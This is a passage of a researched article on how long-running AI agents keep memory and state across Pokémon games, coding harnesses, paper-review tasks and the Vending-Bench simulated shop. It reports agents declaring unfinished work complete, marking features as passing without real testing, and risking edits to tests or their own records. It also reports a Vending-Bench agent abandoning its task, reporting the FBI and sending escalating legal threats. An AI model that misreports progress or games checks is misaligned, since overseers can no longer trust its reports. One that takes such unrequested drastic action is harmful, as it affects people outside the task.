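A false note can have the same effect. *Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for misinformation about the game in the agent's goals and summaries, which can take a very long time to undo. The false belief can also come from the model's training. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro had evidently learned about the remake in training, and it spent many hours looking for the tea.

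One loop is documented in unusual detail. It happened on 29 August 2025, when Gemini was playing a modified version of Pokémon Yellow and could write its own notes and tools. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, reconstruct it from the logs:

1. The agent wanted to reach a power plant using Fly, a move that carries the player to a town chosen from a list. The power plant is not on the list.
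2. After repeatedly overshooting in a menu, the agent wrote a small program to choose the right button. It saved a note telling itself to use the program and trust its output.
3. To run the program, the agent had to put the word "tool" where its reply normally listed button presses. It wrote "Down" instead, so the harness pressed Down and never ran the program.
4. The agent's reasoning treated "Down" as the program's advice, and it sent exactly the same command 842 times.

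The loop lasted 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours. It ended when the agent noticed that the cursor was back at the town where it had started, and concluded that it could not use Fly to reach the power plant. The list of towns is short, so the cursor had presumably passed that town many times before. During the loop, the agent mentioned the danger of confirmation bias in its reasoning. Its stored note did not help, because it was an instruction to trust a program that was not running.

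Agents also deleted useful notes. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey describes a run in which Claude deliberately let all its Pokémon faint to escape from a cave. The game moved it to a nearby town, and Claude deleted all its notes about the cave because it wrongly concluded that it had found the way through. A commenter on the follow-up post recalls that Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a certain kind of floor switch looked like. The note helped with later puzzles until the agent deleted it while tidying its files.

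Giving a model more history doesn't reliably prevent repetition either. When the input grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This observation is anecdotal, according to the technical report, but the behavior resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, in which a model's earlier errors made new ones more likely.

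Notes worked well when they were accurate and the agent could recognise what it was looking for. Opus 4.5 searched a large park systematically in about 8,000 steps. It left one necessary item behind, but when it needed the item much later, it followed its notes straight back. Repeated attempts can also be useful when the agent tries something different each time. In the modified Pokémon Yellow, Gemini reached the final opponent four times and won on the fourth attempt, after rewriting its battle instructions many times.

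### Model or harness

Gemini 2.5 Pro took 813 hours to finish Pokémon Blue in its first run and 406.5 hours in its second. Collecting two essential items in the park took 17 attempts in the first run and 5 in the second. But the second run also used a newer version of the model, a finished harness instead of one still under development, and a prompt to play as if it had never seen the game. We can't tell from these two runs how much each change contributed.

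The choice of model makes a large difference even within the same harness. In Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in roughly half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The biggest difference came in a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous, but when it had no safer options left, it stepped into one and found the way forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck to its false assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the badge.

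Karten and colleagues also ran the opposite comparison, with the same model in different harnesses. The minimal harness gave the model the screen, a text map of the visible area and the buttons, but no memory store. Their system, Continual Harness, began with the same interface, but at regular intervals the model reviewed its recent play and edited its instructions, its notes, its specialised helper agents and a library of reusable programs. The researchers tested three sizes of Gemini 3 on the first part of Pokémon Emerald, which they divided into 31 milestones, with at least three runs per condition. The table gives median results.

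| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 (best version) |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3 to 13%, at similar or higher cost |

The strongest model got almost as far without a memory store, but at a higher cost. The weakest model did worse with the additional tools. Stored facts also contributed little to the savings. The agent saw the titles of all its notes at every step, but it never referred to most of them again. Karten and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the reusable programs, mainly ones that find a path around obstacles. These programs are external memory in the broad sense, but they store a skill rather than a record of where the agent has been.

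Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. The follow-up post chiefly credits better vision, since the model could see the floor switches that had held up Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the last cave. But the harness had also changed, letting the agent zoom in on the screen, store screenshots and press more buttons per step. The model was also lucky to have thrown away an item that earlier models had used to leave caves, undoing their progress. Without a run of the older models in the new harness, these explanations are hard to separate. All these models had also read about the game in training, so none of the runs is a pure test of memory.

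A month later, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, does not say what notes, if any, the harness kept. It does say that in Slay the Spire, a card game, access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times more than the older Opus 4.8's. The announcement gives no scores, but the result fits the pattern in Pokémon Emerald, where only a capable model made good use of the additional tools.

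Both Pokémon projects also tried using a second copy of the model as a critic. In Zhang's harness, the critic read the main agent's input every 25 turns and pointed out likely mistakes, but according to the technical report, it was also one cause of the agent's fixations. Claude's harness no longer had a critic by the time Opus 4.7 finished the game.

### Behavioural state decay

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested a more restricted kind of second agent in a controlled experiment. They use the term *behavioural state decay* for a failure in which information that should shape an agent's actions stops influencing its next decision, even though it may still be in the context window. For example, an agent might read a requirement early on and violate it later while fixing an unrelated bug, or see a command fail and then try almost the same command again.

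The term covers both dropped state, which has to be stored somewhere, and ignored state, which only has to be made prominent again. Wu and colleagues measure how many tasks agents complete, not how often they repeat themselves, so their experiment tests whether a remedy works but doesn't show how common either failure is.

Their system leaves the acting agent unchanged and runs a second model, the memory agent, alongside it. At every step, the memory agent receives the task description, the last eight messages and a memory bank with three parts:

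- a *status* field, which tracks progress and open problems and which the acting agent never sees
- *knowledge*, meaning facts that should stay true during the task, such as requirements, file locations and verified details about a customer
- *procedural* entries, which record what the agent has tried and what happened

The memory agent first edits the bank. It can't rewrite it freely, but has four calls: one updates the status, one saves a fact, one saves an experience and one deletes an entry. It then either writes a short reminder for the acting agent or stays silent. In simplified notation, with x for the task, wₜ for the recent messages and Bₜ for the bank:

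Bₜ ~ π_edit(x, wₜ, Bₜ₋₁)

iₜ ~ π_intervene(x, wₜ, Bₜ)

Here iₜ is either a reminder or nothing. The harness adds a reminder only to the next call, so it doesn't stay in the input for later calls. The prompt discourages the memory agent from giving general advice or repeating what is already in the latest observation.

The memory agent is as stateless as the agent it helps. It sees only eight messages at a time, so it has to save a fact while the fact is still among them. Its separate editing phase gives it a regular chance to do this, much like the fixed update step that worked well in Hangman.

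### Results on terminal and service tasks

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent edits code and runs programs from a computer's command line, and has to pass hidden tests. In tau²-Bench, it serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, following each company's rules. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout. The task counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

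| Benchmark | Tasks | Acting model | Passed without memory agent | Passed with memory agent | Extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 85 | Sonnet 4.5 | 32 (37.6%) | 39 (45.9%) | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 85 | Opus 4.6 | 37 (43.5%) | 39 (45.9%) | 2 |
| tau²-Bench | 278 | Sonnet 4.5 | 153 (55.0%) | 172 (61.8%) | 19 |
| tau²-Bench | 278 | Opus 4.6 | 184 (66.2%) | 191 (68.7%) | 7 |

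All four differences favour the memory agent, but some are very small. Two extra tasks out of 85 could easily be chance. The seven extra tasks for Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence, but how much better depends on how many tasks changed from failure to success and how many changed the other way, which Wu and colleagues do not report. If the memory agent turned seven failures into successes and no successes into failures, chance would produce a result this uneven only about one time in 64. If it turned twelve failures into successes and five successes into failures, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

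The logs show that reminders clearly helped in some cases. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to write a program for adaptive rejection sampling, a statistical method, and its attempts to edit a file kept failing. The memory agent tracked the failed edits and later supplied a workaround suited to that computer. In another task, the agent was writing a pattern to find internet addresses in a log. The memory agent reminded it that its latest version broke a requirement in the instructions and missed addresses containing single-digit numbers.

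In an airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. Without the memory agent, the acting agent took the customer's word and paid compensation, even though a tool had already returned the correct record. When the memory agent was present, it reminded the acting agent to rely on the verified record.

Wu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how reminders help, so the cases do not show how often reminders help. The researchers also found harmful or useless reminders, in which the memory agent presented a guess too confidently, repeated something the acting agent already knew, or raised an unnecessary concern that led to extra checks.

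### How much the memory contributes

When Opus 4.6 is the memory agent for Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet gets advice from a stronger model as well as a memory. Opus reads the recent messages at every step, so it may catch mistakes unrelated to forgetting. On tau²-Bench, Opus alone passed 184 tasks, 12 more than Sonnet with the memory agent. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet with the memory agent passed two more tasks than Opus alone.

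When Opus helps Opus, there is no difference in ability between helper and agent, and the gains shrink to two and seven tasks. Even these runs use extra computation, because a model reviews the work at every step. A fair test of stored memory would therefore keep the reviewer and remove only its memory bank.

Wu and colleagues ran that test on tau²-Bench, with Sonnet 4.5 as the acting agent. They also tried forcing a reminder at every step, showing the acting agent the whole bank instead of a reminder, and replacing the system with Mem0, one of the retrieval systems that had failed in Hangman. The table again shows their percentages as numbers of tasks passed.

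| Version | Airline (of 50) | Retail (of 114) | Telecom (of 114) | All 278 tasks | Average of the three domain scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 34 | 56 | 63 | 153 (55.0%) | 57.5% |
| Full system | 39 | 65 | 66 | 170 (61.2%) | 64.3% |
| Reminder at every step | 36 | 67 | 68 | 171 (61.5%) | 63.5% |
| Reminders without a memory bank | 31 | 62 | 76 | 169 (60.8%) | 61.0% |
| Whole bank shown at every step | 37 | 60 | 66 | 163 (58.6%) | 61.5% |
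| Mem0 | 34 | 68 | 67 | 169 (60.8%) | 62.1% |

The full system passed 17 more tasks than Sonnet alone. Reminders without a memory bank passed 16 more, so the bank itself added one task across the whole benchmark. Mem0 also passed 16 more than Sonnet alone. The full system scored two tasks lower here than in the main results, and the paper does not explain this difference, which is larger than the system's one-task lead over either alternative.

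How the stored information reached the acting agent seems to have mattered more. Showing it the whole bank at every step gave the smallest improvement, with seven fewer tasks passed than the full system. This fits the earlier finding that added text can distract a model. The option of staying silent made little difference overall: the version that always sent a reminder passed one more task than the full system.

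In reply, Wu and colleagues point to the average across domains, which weights the airline, shop and telephone company equally. On that average, the full system leads the version without a bank by 3.3 percentage points and Mem0 by 2.2. They argue that the full system gives the most balanced improvement, whereas reminders without a bank produced worse airline results than having no memory agent.

Weighting the three domains equally is reasonable if the aim is to predict how the system would do in a new kind of business. But it gives each of the 50 airline tasks more than twice the weight of a task in the other two domains, and the full system's lead over the version without a bank depends on those 50 tasks. With the bank, the agent passed eight more airline tasks and three more retail tasks, but ten fewer telecom tasks. Each task ran only once per version, so a few lucky or unlucky conversations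 could change the ranking. Wu and colleagues dismiss the one-task lead of constant reminders as ordinary variation between runs, and the full system also leads reminders without a bank by only one task. Like the full system, constant reminders and showing the whole bank improved results in all three domains.

A memory bank may still matter more in longer tasks. In a service conversation, the last eight messages may often contain the fact the agent is about to ignore, so a reviewer can point it out without a memory bank. A long debugging session is more likely to depend on a much older fact. But Wu and colleagues made these comparisons only on tau²-Bench, so the seven extra tasks on Terminal-Bench could have come from the bank, the second opinion or both.

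They also tried a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the memory agent for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 acting agent. On a separate set of command-line tasks, adding the untrained memory agent lowered the average reward from 0.709 to 0.693 and the number of solved tasks from 56 to 54. They then trained the memory agent on examples from a prompted memory agent, followed by reinforcement learning on moments likely to decide a task. With the trained version, the average reward rose to 0.734 and the acting agent solved 58 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, which was not part of the training, the trained version raised the pass rate from 37.6 to 41.1 percent, or three more tasks out of 85.

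## Coding and research over many sessions: keeping task state in files

The terminal and service tasks in Wu and colleagues' test were short enough for one session. Building an application or reviewing a large set of papers can take an agent hours or days and produce far more text than one context window holds. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, begins each session with a fresh context window, according to the company's *How Claude remembers your project*.

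Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares an agent's work over many sessions to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

### Too much at once, or finished too soon

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop over several context windows, to build a copy of the company's chat website, claude.ai. The harness compacted the history whenever the window filled up. The agent still fell short of a production-quality application, failing in two characteristic ways.

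Early on, the agent tried to build everything at once. It often ran out of context in the middle of a feature, so the next session began with half-written code and no notes. The agent then had to guess what had happened, and it spent much of the session getting the basic application to work again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summaries didn't always include clear instructions for the next session.

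Later in a project, a new session would see that many features already worked and declare the job done. Forgetting only partly explains this, since the user's request was one line long and a harness can easily resend it. Nobody had written down which features the user wanted, and neither the request nor the code shows which are missing. An agent that finds 60 working features therefore can't tell whether the user wanted 60 or 200.

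### The setup session and the routine

Anthropic's solution splits the work between one setup session and many coding sessions. The two kinds of session use the same model, tools and system prompt, and differ only in the first message.

1. In the setup session, the model writes a script that starts the application, a progress file for later sessions to add to, and a first commit in Git. Git is a version-control system, which stores successive versions of a project, each with a message describing the change.
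2. It also expands the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 for the copy of claude.ai. Each entry has a description, steps for testing it and a pass mark that starts as "false". For the "New Chat" button, the steps include clicking it and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar.
3. Each coding session starts by reading the progress file, the recent commits and the feature list. It starts the application and checks that the basics still work, for example by sending a chat message and waiting for a reply. If the last session left something broken, it repairs that first.
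4. It then chooses one unfinished feature, builds it and tests it in a browser as a user would.
5. If the test succeeds, it changes the pass mark, commits the code and adds a summary to the progress file.

The feature list records what the code could not show, and the commits let a session undo a bad change. Because the notes may be wrong, the start-up check compares them with the running application before the agent builds on them.

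The agent could also damage its own records. In its prompt, Anthropic instructs the agent in strong terms to change only the pass marks in the feature list. The list is in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) is a talk by two Anthropic employees that presents the same routine. The published account of the talk adds that the format cannot prevent a destructive edit.

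A pass mark is also only as reliable as the test behind it. Without explicit instructions, Claude tended to mark features as complete after checking the code but not the working page. Tools for operating a browser improved this greatly. However, Claude could not see the browser's built-in pop-up windows through these tools, and features that relied on those windows tended to have more bugs.

The routine is slow. The instructions for *autonomous coding*, a packaged version of Anthropic's demonstration, put each coding session at 5 to 15 minutes and the feature list at 200 items. At one feature per session, completing the list would take about 17 to 50 hours.

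Anthropic gives no success rates and does not describe a run that kept the prompts and browser tools but left out the files. Its remedy also changed the instructions, the order of work and the testing, so it is impossible to tell how much the files contributed. Other developers arrived at similar designs. *Long-running Agents* describes the "Ralph loop", in which a short script keeps starting fresh sessions that share a task list and a progress file. According to an article on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, OpenAI treats the documents, plans and decision logs in a project's repository as the record that its Codex agent can use.

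### One handover

Suppose that the agent repairing the online shop, where a test reported a total one cent too high, reaches the end of a session after correcting the tax module. Prabaker and Wilson recommend a dated log of what the agent tried, which bug it found, how it fixed the bug, whether the fix worked and what state the project is now in. An invented entry along these lines:

```
14 May, session 9
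Bug: order totals one cent too high.
Cause: tax.py rounded each item before adding.
Fix: tax.py now rounds the total once. Commit 8f3c2.
Ruled out: currency converter. Orders without conversion
  were wrong too.
Tests: 41 of 42 pass. test_partial_refund fails because
  refunds.py still rounds each item.
Expected amounts in the tests are right (the shop's
  accountant confirmed them). Do not change them.
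Not checked: printed invoices.
Next: fix refunds.py, then try feature 57 (partial refund)
  in the browser.
```

The next session can check most of this before relying on it:

1. It looks at the latest commits. 8f3c2 should be the newest and should change the tax module but not the tests. A later commit would mean that someone has worked on the project since, so the entry may be out of date.
2. It opens the feature list and finds feature 57 still marked as failing, which agrees with the entry.
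3. It starts the shop and places an order. If the total is wrong, the fix did not work, and the session deals with that first.
4. It runs the tests and expects exactly one failure. A second one would point to a problem that the last session missed or caused.
5. It corrects the refunds module, runs the tests again and makes a partial refund in the browser. Then it marks feature 57 as passing, commits the change and writes a new entry, which repeats that nobody has checked the invoices.

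Now suppose the file contains only "tests fixed, continue". "Tests fixed" could mean that the code now passes the tests. If the agent reads it that way in the next session, it will expect 42 passes, find 41, and perhaps blame the new tax code and undo a correct change. "Tests fixed" could also mean that the agent edited the tests last session. If the agent reads it that way, it may change the expected amount in the refund test to match the bug, and then no test will show that refunds are wrong. "Continue" doesn't name a task, so the agent might pick a feature at random, or see a shop that seems to work and declare it finished.

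The agent can recover some of the missing information by reading the commit to see which lines changed and running the tests to see which one fails. But the accountant's confirmation and the unchecked invoices were never in the code, so the invoices may stay wrong until a customer complains. A template from walkinglabs guards against this by requiring the agent to record what is still broken or unverified before each session ends.

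### What a summary keeps

A harness can avoid handovers by compacting one long session. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, Claude Code has the model summarise its history, emphasising design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

Isabella He's tutorial for Anthropic's developers, *Context engineering* (2026), shows what one such summary kept. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to compare eight organisms used in ageing research. It read eight synthetic review articles of about 41,000 tokens each, in two batches of four, and was supposed to write a note after each batch. Without compaction, its input grew to 335,279 tokens. That fits in Sonnet 4.6's million-token window, but a model limited to 200,000 tokens would have stopped partway through.

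In a second run, compaction started once the input passed 180,000 tokens. A summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced the whole history, and the largest input fell to 169,164 tokens. That figure is below the trigger, so it must exclude the pass that wrote the summary. The summary contained much of what a progress file would. It recorded that the first batch was complete and that the agent had read the second batch but not yet written its note.

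The summary kept all three main facts that the tutorial checked for, such as the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of three obscure figures from the appendices. This was a single run with six facts, and the check was crude because it searched the summary for strings such as "18", which could have matched some other number. Still, one would expect this pattern from such strong compression.

The loss did little harm here because the agent could reopen the articles. In a coding session, the only record of a failed fix may be in the history that the summary replaces. Developers can tell the model what to preserve, but Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know which parts of the history later steps will need. The hosted service it describes therefore keeps a complete log of events outside the context window. The agent can reread any part of the log, such as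 the events just before a particular action, and if the harness crashes, a new one can resume from the last event. *Building an internal agent* describes a smaller version of this idea, which lets the agent search its old context as if it were a file. In both systems, the agent will look up old history only if it has some sign that information is missing.

### What newer models no longer need

Anthropic's March 2026 follow-up, *Harness design for long-running application development*, explains why the company's earlier harness started fresh sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed what Anthropic calls "context anxiety": it began to wrap up work too early as it approached its perceived context limit. Starting a new session with a written handover fixed this, but compaction did not, since the same agent carried on with a shorter history.

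The behaviour had largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the fresh starts had become "dead weight". In the talk, Prabaker places the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic then removed other parts of the harness one at a time.

| Part of the harness | November 2025 | Later version with Opus 4.5 | Later version with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
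| Context | Fresh sessions | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
| Order of work | One feature at a time | One feature at a time | One long build |
| Written specification | Feature list from the setup session | Plan by a separate agent | Plan by a separate agent |
| Testing | By the coding agent | Separate evaluator after each feature | Separate evaluator after the build |
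| Shared state | Files | Files | Files |

Opus 4.6 worked on a music-production program for more than two hours without needing the task divided into features. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The builder still tended to leave features unfinished. A second agent, the evaluator, discovered this by using the program, rather than from a better record of earlier work. It found that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything, and that users could not drag clips along the timeline.

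The written plan also stayed, because without it Opus 4.6 started coding straight away and built a less complete application. But the plan became less detailed because, as Wilson explained in the talk, the setup session's list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to repeat that session's design mistakes.

Instructions have shrunk further since then. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This is evidence that newer models need less guidance, but not that they need less stored state. The same article reports that Claude Code now saves memories automatically, whereas users once had to ask it to. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming",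 a scheduled process the company added in May 2026 that reviews past sessions and tidies the stored memories.

Stored notes still have to fit in the context window along with everything else. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of a session (Rijo, 2026, *Agent memory*).

### How much the memory tool added

In September 2025, Anthropic published one of the few figures relevant to how much files help. Its *memory tool* lets Claude create, read, edit and delete files in a directory that persists between conversations. When a developer turns on the tool, Anthropic adds an instruction telling the model to check this directory first, record its progress there and assume it may be interrupted. *Context editing*, released at the same time, automatically removes old tool results from the input when it nears its length limit.

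Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that using the memory tool and context editing together improved performance by 39 percent over the baseline on an internal set of search tasks with many steps. Context editing alone improved it by 29 percent.

About three quarters of the gain therefore came from deleting text. If the percentages are relative to the baseline score, adding the memory tool to context editing raised performance from 1.29 to 1.39 times the baseline, a further gain of about 8 percent. Anthropic does not publish the baseline score, the number of tasks or the margin of error, so this further gain is uncertain. It also reports no result for the memory tool alone.

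Secondary accounts can easily misreport this as a result about memory. The caption at the top of Rijo's article attributes the whole 39 percent to agent memory, although the text below it gives both figures correctly.

Deleting old results could help in two ways. The model has less irrelevant text to distract it, and the agent is less likely to run out of space before it finishes. In a separate 100-turn web-search test, context editing let agents complete tasks that would otherwise have exhausted the window, and it reduced token use by 84 percent. An agent that runs out of space scores badly whatever it remembers, so part of the 29 percent may come from more agents finishing.

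### InfiAgent

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, compared the same models with and without files. InfiAgent keeps everything lasting in a folder: plans, partial results, notes and logs. Call the contents of the folder at step t Fₜ. Each action aₜ may create, change or delete files, and the harness then builds the next input from scratch:

Fₜ₊₁ = T(Fₜ, aₜ)

cₜ = g(Fₜ, the last 10 actions)

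T is the effect of an action on the folder, and g is a fixed procedure that combines a snapshot of the folder with the ten most recent actions. The input cₜ stays about the same length however long the task lasts. At regular intervals, the agent also updates the plan and the progress markers in its files.

A main agent plans the work and hands out subtasks to specialised agents. Long documents never enter the main agent's input. When it needs information from a paper, it calls a tool that starts a separate model, which reads the paper and returns only the answer.

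Yu and colleagues stress that the folder discards nothing, unlike a summary. But the snapshot is limited in size while the folder keeps growing, so most of the stored text is outside the input at any given step, and the agent has to know which file to open.

In the main test, the agent received a list of 80 academic papers and had to read each one, write a short summary and rate its relevance. The score was the number of papers whose summary included at least one point from the text, beyond the title and publication details. The version without files used compressed long prompts instead.

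| System | Model | Average of 80 papers | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent | GPT-OSS 20B | 67.1 | 15 | 80 |
| Without files | GPT-OSS 20B | 3.2 | 1 | 7 |
| InfiAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 80 | 80 |
| Without files | Gemini 3 Flash | 21.1 | 20 | 25 |
| InfiAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0 | 80 | 80 |
| Without files | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.7 | 11 | 77 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.1 | 11 | 80 |
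| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cursor | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The two stronger models covered every paper in every run with files, while no model averaged more than 28 papers without them. These differences are large, and for Gemini and GPT-OSS the ranges with and without files don't overlap.

Without files, Sonnet 4.5 could nearly finish the task, covering 77 papers in its best run, but it rarely did. Its worst run covered 11 papers and its average was 27.7, so at most about a quarter of the runs can have reached 77. Files made its results dependable, but they did less for the dependability of the small model, whose worst run covered only 15 papers even with InfiAgent. Yu and colleagues do not state how many runs they made, so it is hard to judge how often such bad runs occur.

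The comparison with Cursor, a commercial coding tool, probably does not measure memory, because an agent that stops after one paper has had little to forget. Yu and colleagues found that the weaker systems often ended early, skipped papers or only restated titles, and they acknowledge that commercial products may have built-in stopping rules that save time or money.

Even the comparison within InfiAgent doesn't show that the task requires a folder of files. To know which of the 80 papers remain, an agent needs one bit per paper, and it doesn't have to reread the summaries it has finished. If compressing the prompt makes the agent lose its place in the list, it will do badly however much else the prompt preserves. A fairer test would have added a checklist of finished papers to that prompt, or kept the answers from the separate reader in full. At 200 tokens per paper, 80 answers would take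 up 16,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues conclude that long context cannot replace persistent state, but they tested compressed context, which is a weaker alternative than an intact transcript.

InfiAgent with GPT-OSS 20B scored 41.45 on DeepResearch, a benchmark of research reports. That ranks it 13th of the 29 systems listed, ahead of several with larger models but well behind the best, which scored 52.44. The researchers didn't repeat this test without files, so the result can't show what the files contributed.

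Yu and colleagues warn that files do not improve the model's reasoning. If an agent reaches a wrong conclusion and writes it to the folder, later steps and other agents may build on it. Yu and colleagues consider this risk greatest with small models on very long tasks, and they recommend validation or human oversight where mistakes would have serious consequences. In the literature review, for example, an agent might misread a paper, save a false summary and mark the paper as done. The paper would count as covered in the score, and no agent would have a reason to reopen it because it is marked as done.

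## A simulated shop and changed facts: keeping the agent's beliefs in step with the world

Unlike an academic paper, a shop keeps changing whether or not the agent is looking, so a summary that was correct can become wrong. Stock sells out, suppliers raise their prices and deliveries come late. Luo and colleagues claim that memory modules keep an agent's beliefs in step with such changes.

A store can't keep the agent's beliefs current on its own, because its contents change only when somebody writes to it. The agent has to observe a change, record it, and later retrieve the new record instead of the old one. It may never record the change, because it didn't look or didn't write down what it saw, or it may act on a record that is no longer true. Luo and colleagues discuss outdated records elsewhere in their survey, warning that they often cause failures with no visible sign and can still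 look relevant to a search. For example, a note of last month's cola price matches the question "What does cola cost?" as well as a note of today's price.

### Notes about a world that resets

For this claim, Luo and colleagues cite two works, one of which is *CLIN* (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023), now mainly of historical interest. Majumder and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4 a series of science tasks in a text-based virtual world, such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant. The agent could try each task up to five times, and after each try the model reviewed what had happened and rewrote a list of notes about cause and effect. The notes took the form "X is necessary to Y" for actions that helped and "X does not contribute to Y" for actions that didn't. The words "may" and "should" marked how certain each note was. In one house with a broken stove, the agent noted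 that it should use a lighter to heat the pot.

Across 18 tasks, the average score rose from 48.6 out of 100 on the first trial to 62.2 on the last. When the model wrote free-form advice instead of causal notes, the average was about 6 points lower.

These gains don't show that the notes kept up with a changing world, because the simulator reset the world after every trial, so a note that was true in the first trial was still true in the fifth. A second test comes closer to testing that. The agent condensed its notes from ten versions of a task's surroundings into general advice, then tried the same task in a version it had never seen. Its first attempts scored 52.7 on average, only about 4 points higher than without notes, and on 9 of the 18 tasks it scored lower than without them.

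In one failure, a sensible note misled the agent. The agent needed an oven or furnace to boil gallium, a metal. It had one note that boiling requires the stove and another that a different heat source may be necessary if the first is too weak, but it kept retrieving the note about the stove.

### The vending machine

A year and a half later, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents in a world that changes while they work. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The run ends early if it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by e-mail and waits a few days for them to reach a storage room. A second agent plays a person on site who moves goods from storage into the machine, sets prices and collects the cash.

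GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real companies. A formula determines each day's sales from each product's normal price, normal sales and price elasticity (how strongly sales fall as the price rises), as well as the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer. Each tool call moves the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours.

The model's input held only the last 30,000 tokens of history. To make up for this limit, Backlund and Petersson gave the agent three external stores with no size limit:

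- a *scratchpad* for free text
- a *key-value store*, in which the agent looks up an entry by its exact name, such as "supplier e-mail"
- a *vector database*, which the agent searches by similarity

The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold goods at wholesale prices. Each model ran five times, for up to 2,000 messages. One person also did the task for five hours.

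| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day when sales stopped | Average day when the window was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling on day 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
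| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model, as well as between models. Sonnet's average was more than two and a half times the person's result, and in its best run it tracked the remaining stock of each product and found that sales rose at weekends. But only three of its five runs made money, and in at least one it sold nothing.

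### Goods that had not arrived

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. Backlund and Petersson describe how it went wrong:

1. The agent had ordered goods, and the supplier's e-mail gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, the agent took the goods to be in storage. In the simulation, a delivery could arrive later in the day.
2. It told the on-site agent to fill the machine. The on-site agent reported an error, because there was nothing to put in it.
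3. The agent concluded that the system had failed. It also wrongly believed that the run would end after ten days without sales.
4. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, and announced that the business was closing.
5. The simulation kept charging $2 a day. The agent thought it had closed the business, so it took the charge for theft and reported it to the FBI.
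6. When the software told it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead. By its own count, it still had $476.

The agent's first mistake was to treat a forecast as an observation. The e-mail gave the time when the supplier *expected* to deliver. Forgetting did not cause this mistake, and a memory module would have preserved it, like the false notes in the Pokémon runs. The later steps follow fairly logically from the earlier ones. The daily charge would have been suspicious if the business really had closed.

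Most of the collapses, in both strong and weak models, began with the same misunderstanding about deliveries. A person could have recovered by waiting for the delivery confirmation e-mail or checking storage again later.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked storage once, before the goods came, and never checked again, so its belief that they were missing soon became false. It wrote to the supplier every day, cutting the notice it gave before legal action from 30 days to one second. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money, although it had a tool that showed the balance.

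Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on the business for more than 800 messages, then recovered. It reread an old e-mail about the delivery and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to fill the machine. The failure was therefore not evidence that the goods were still missing. The agent had the machine filled and made some sales.

### Full windows and larger windows

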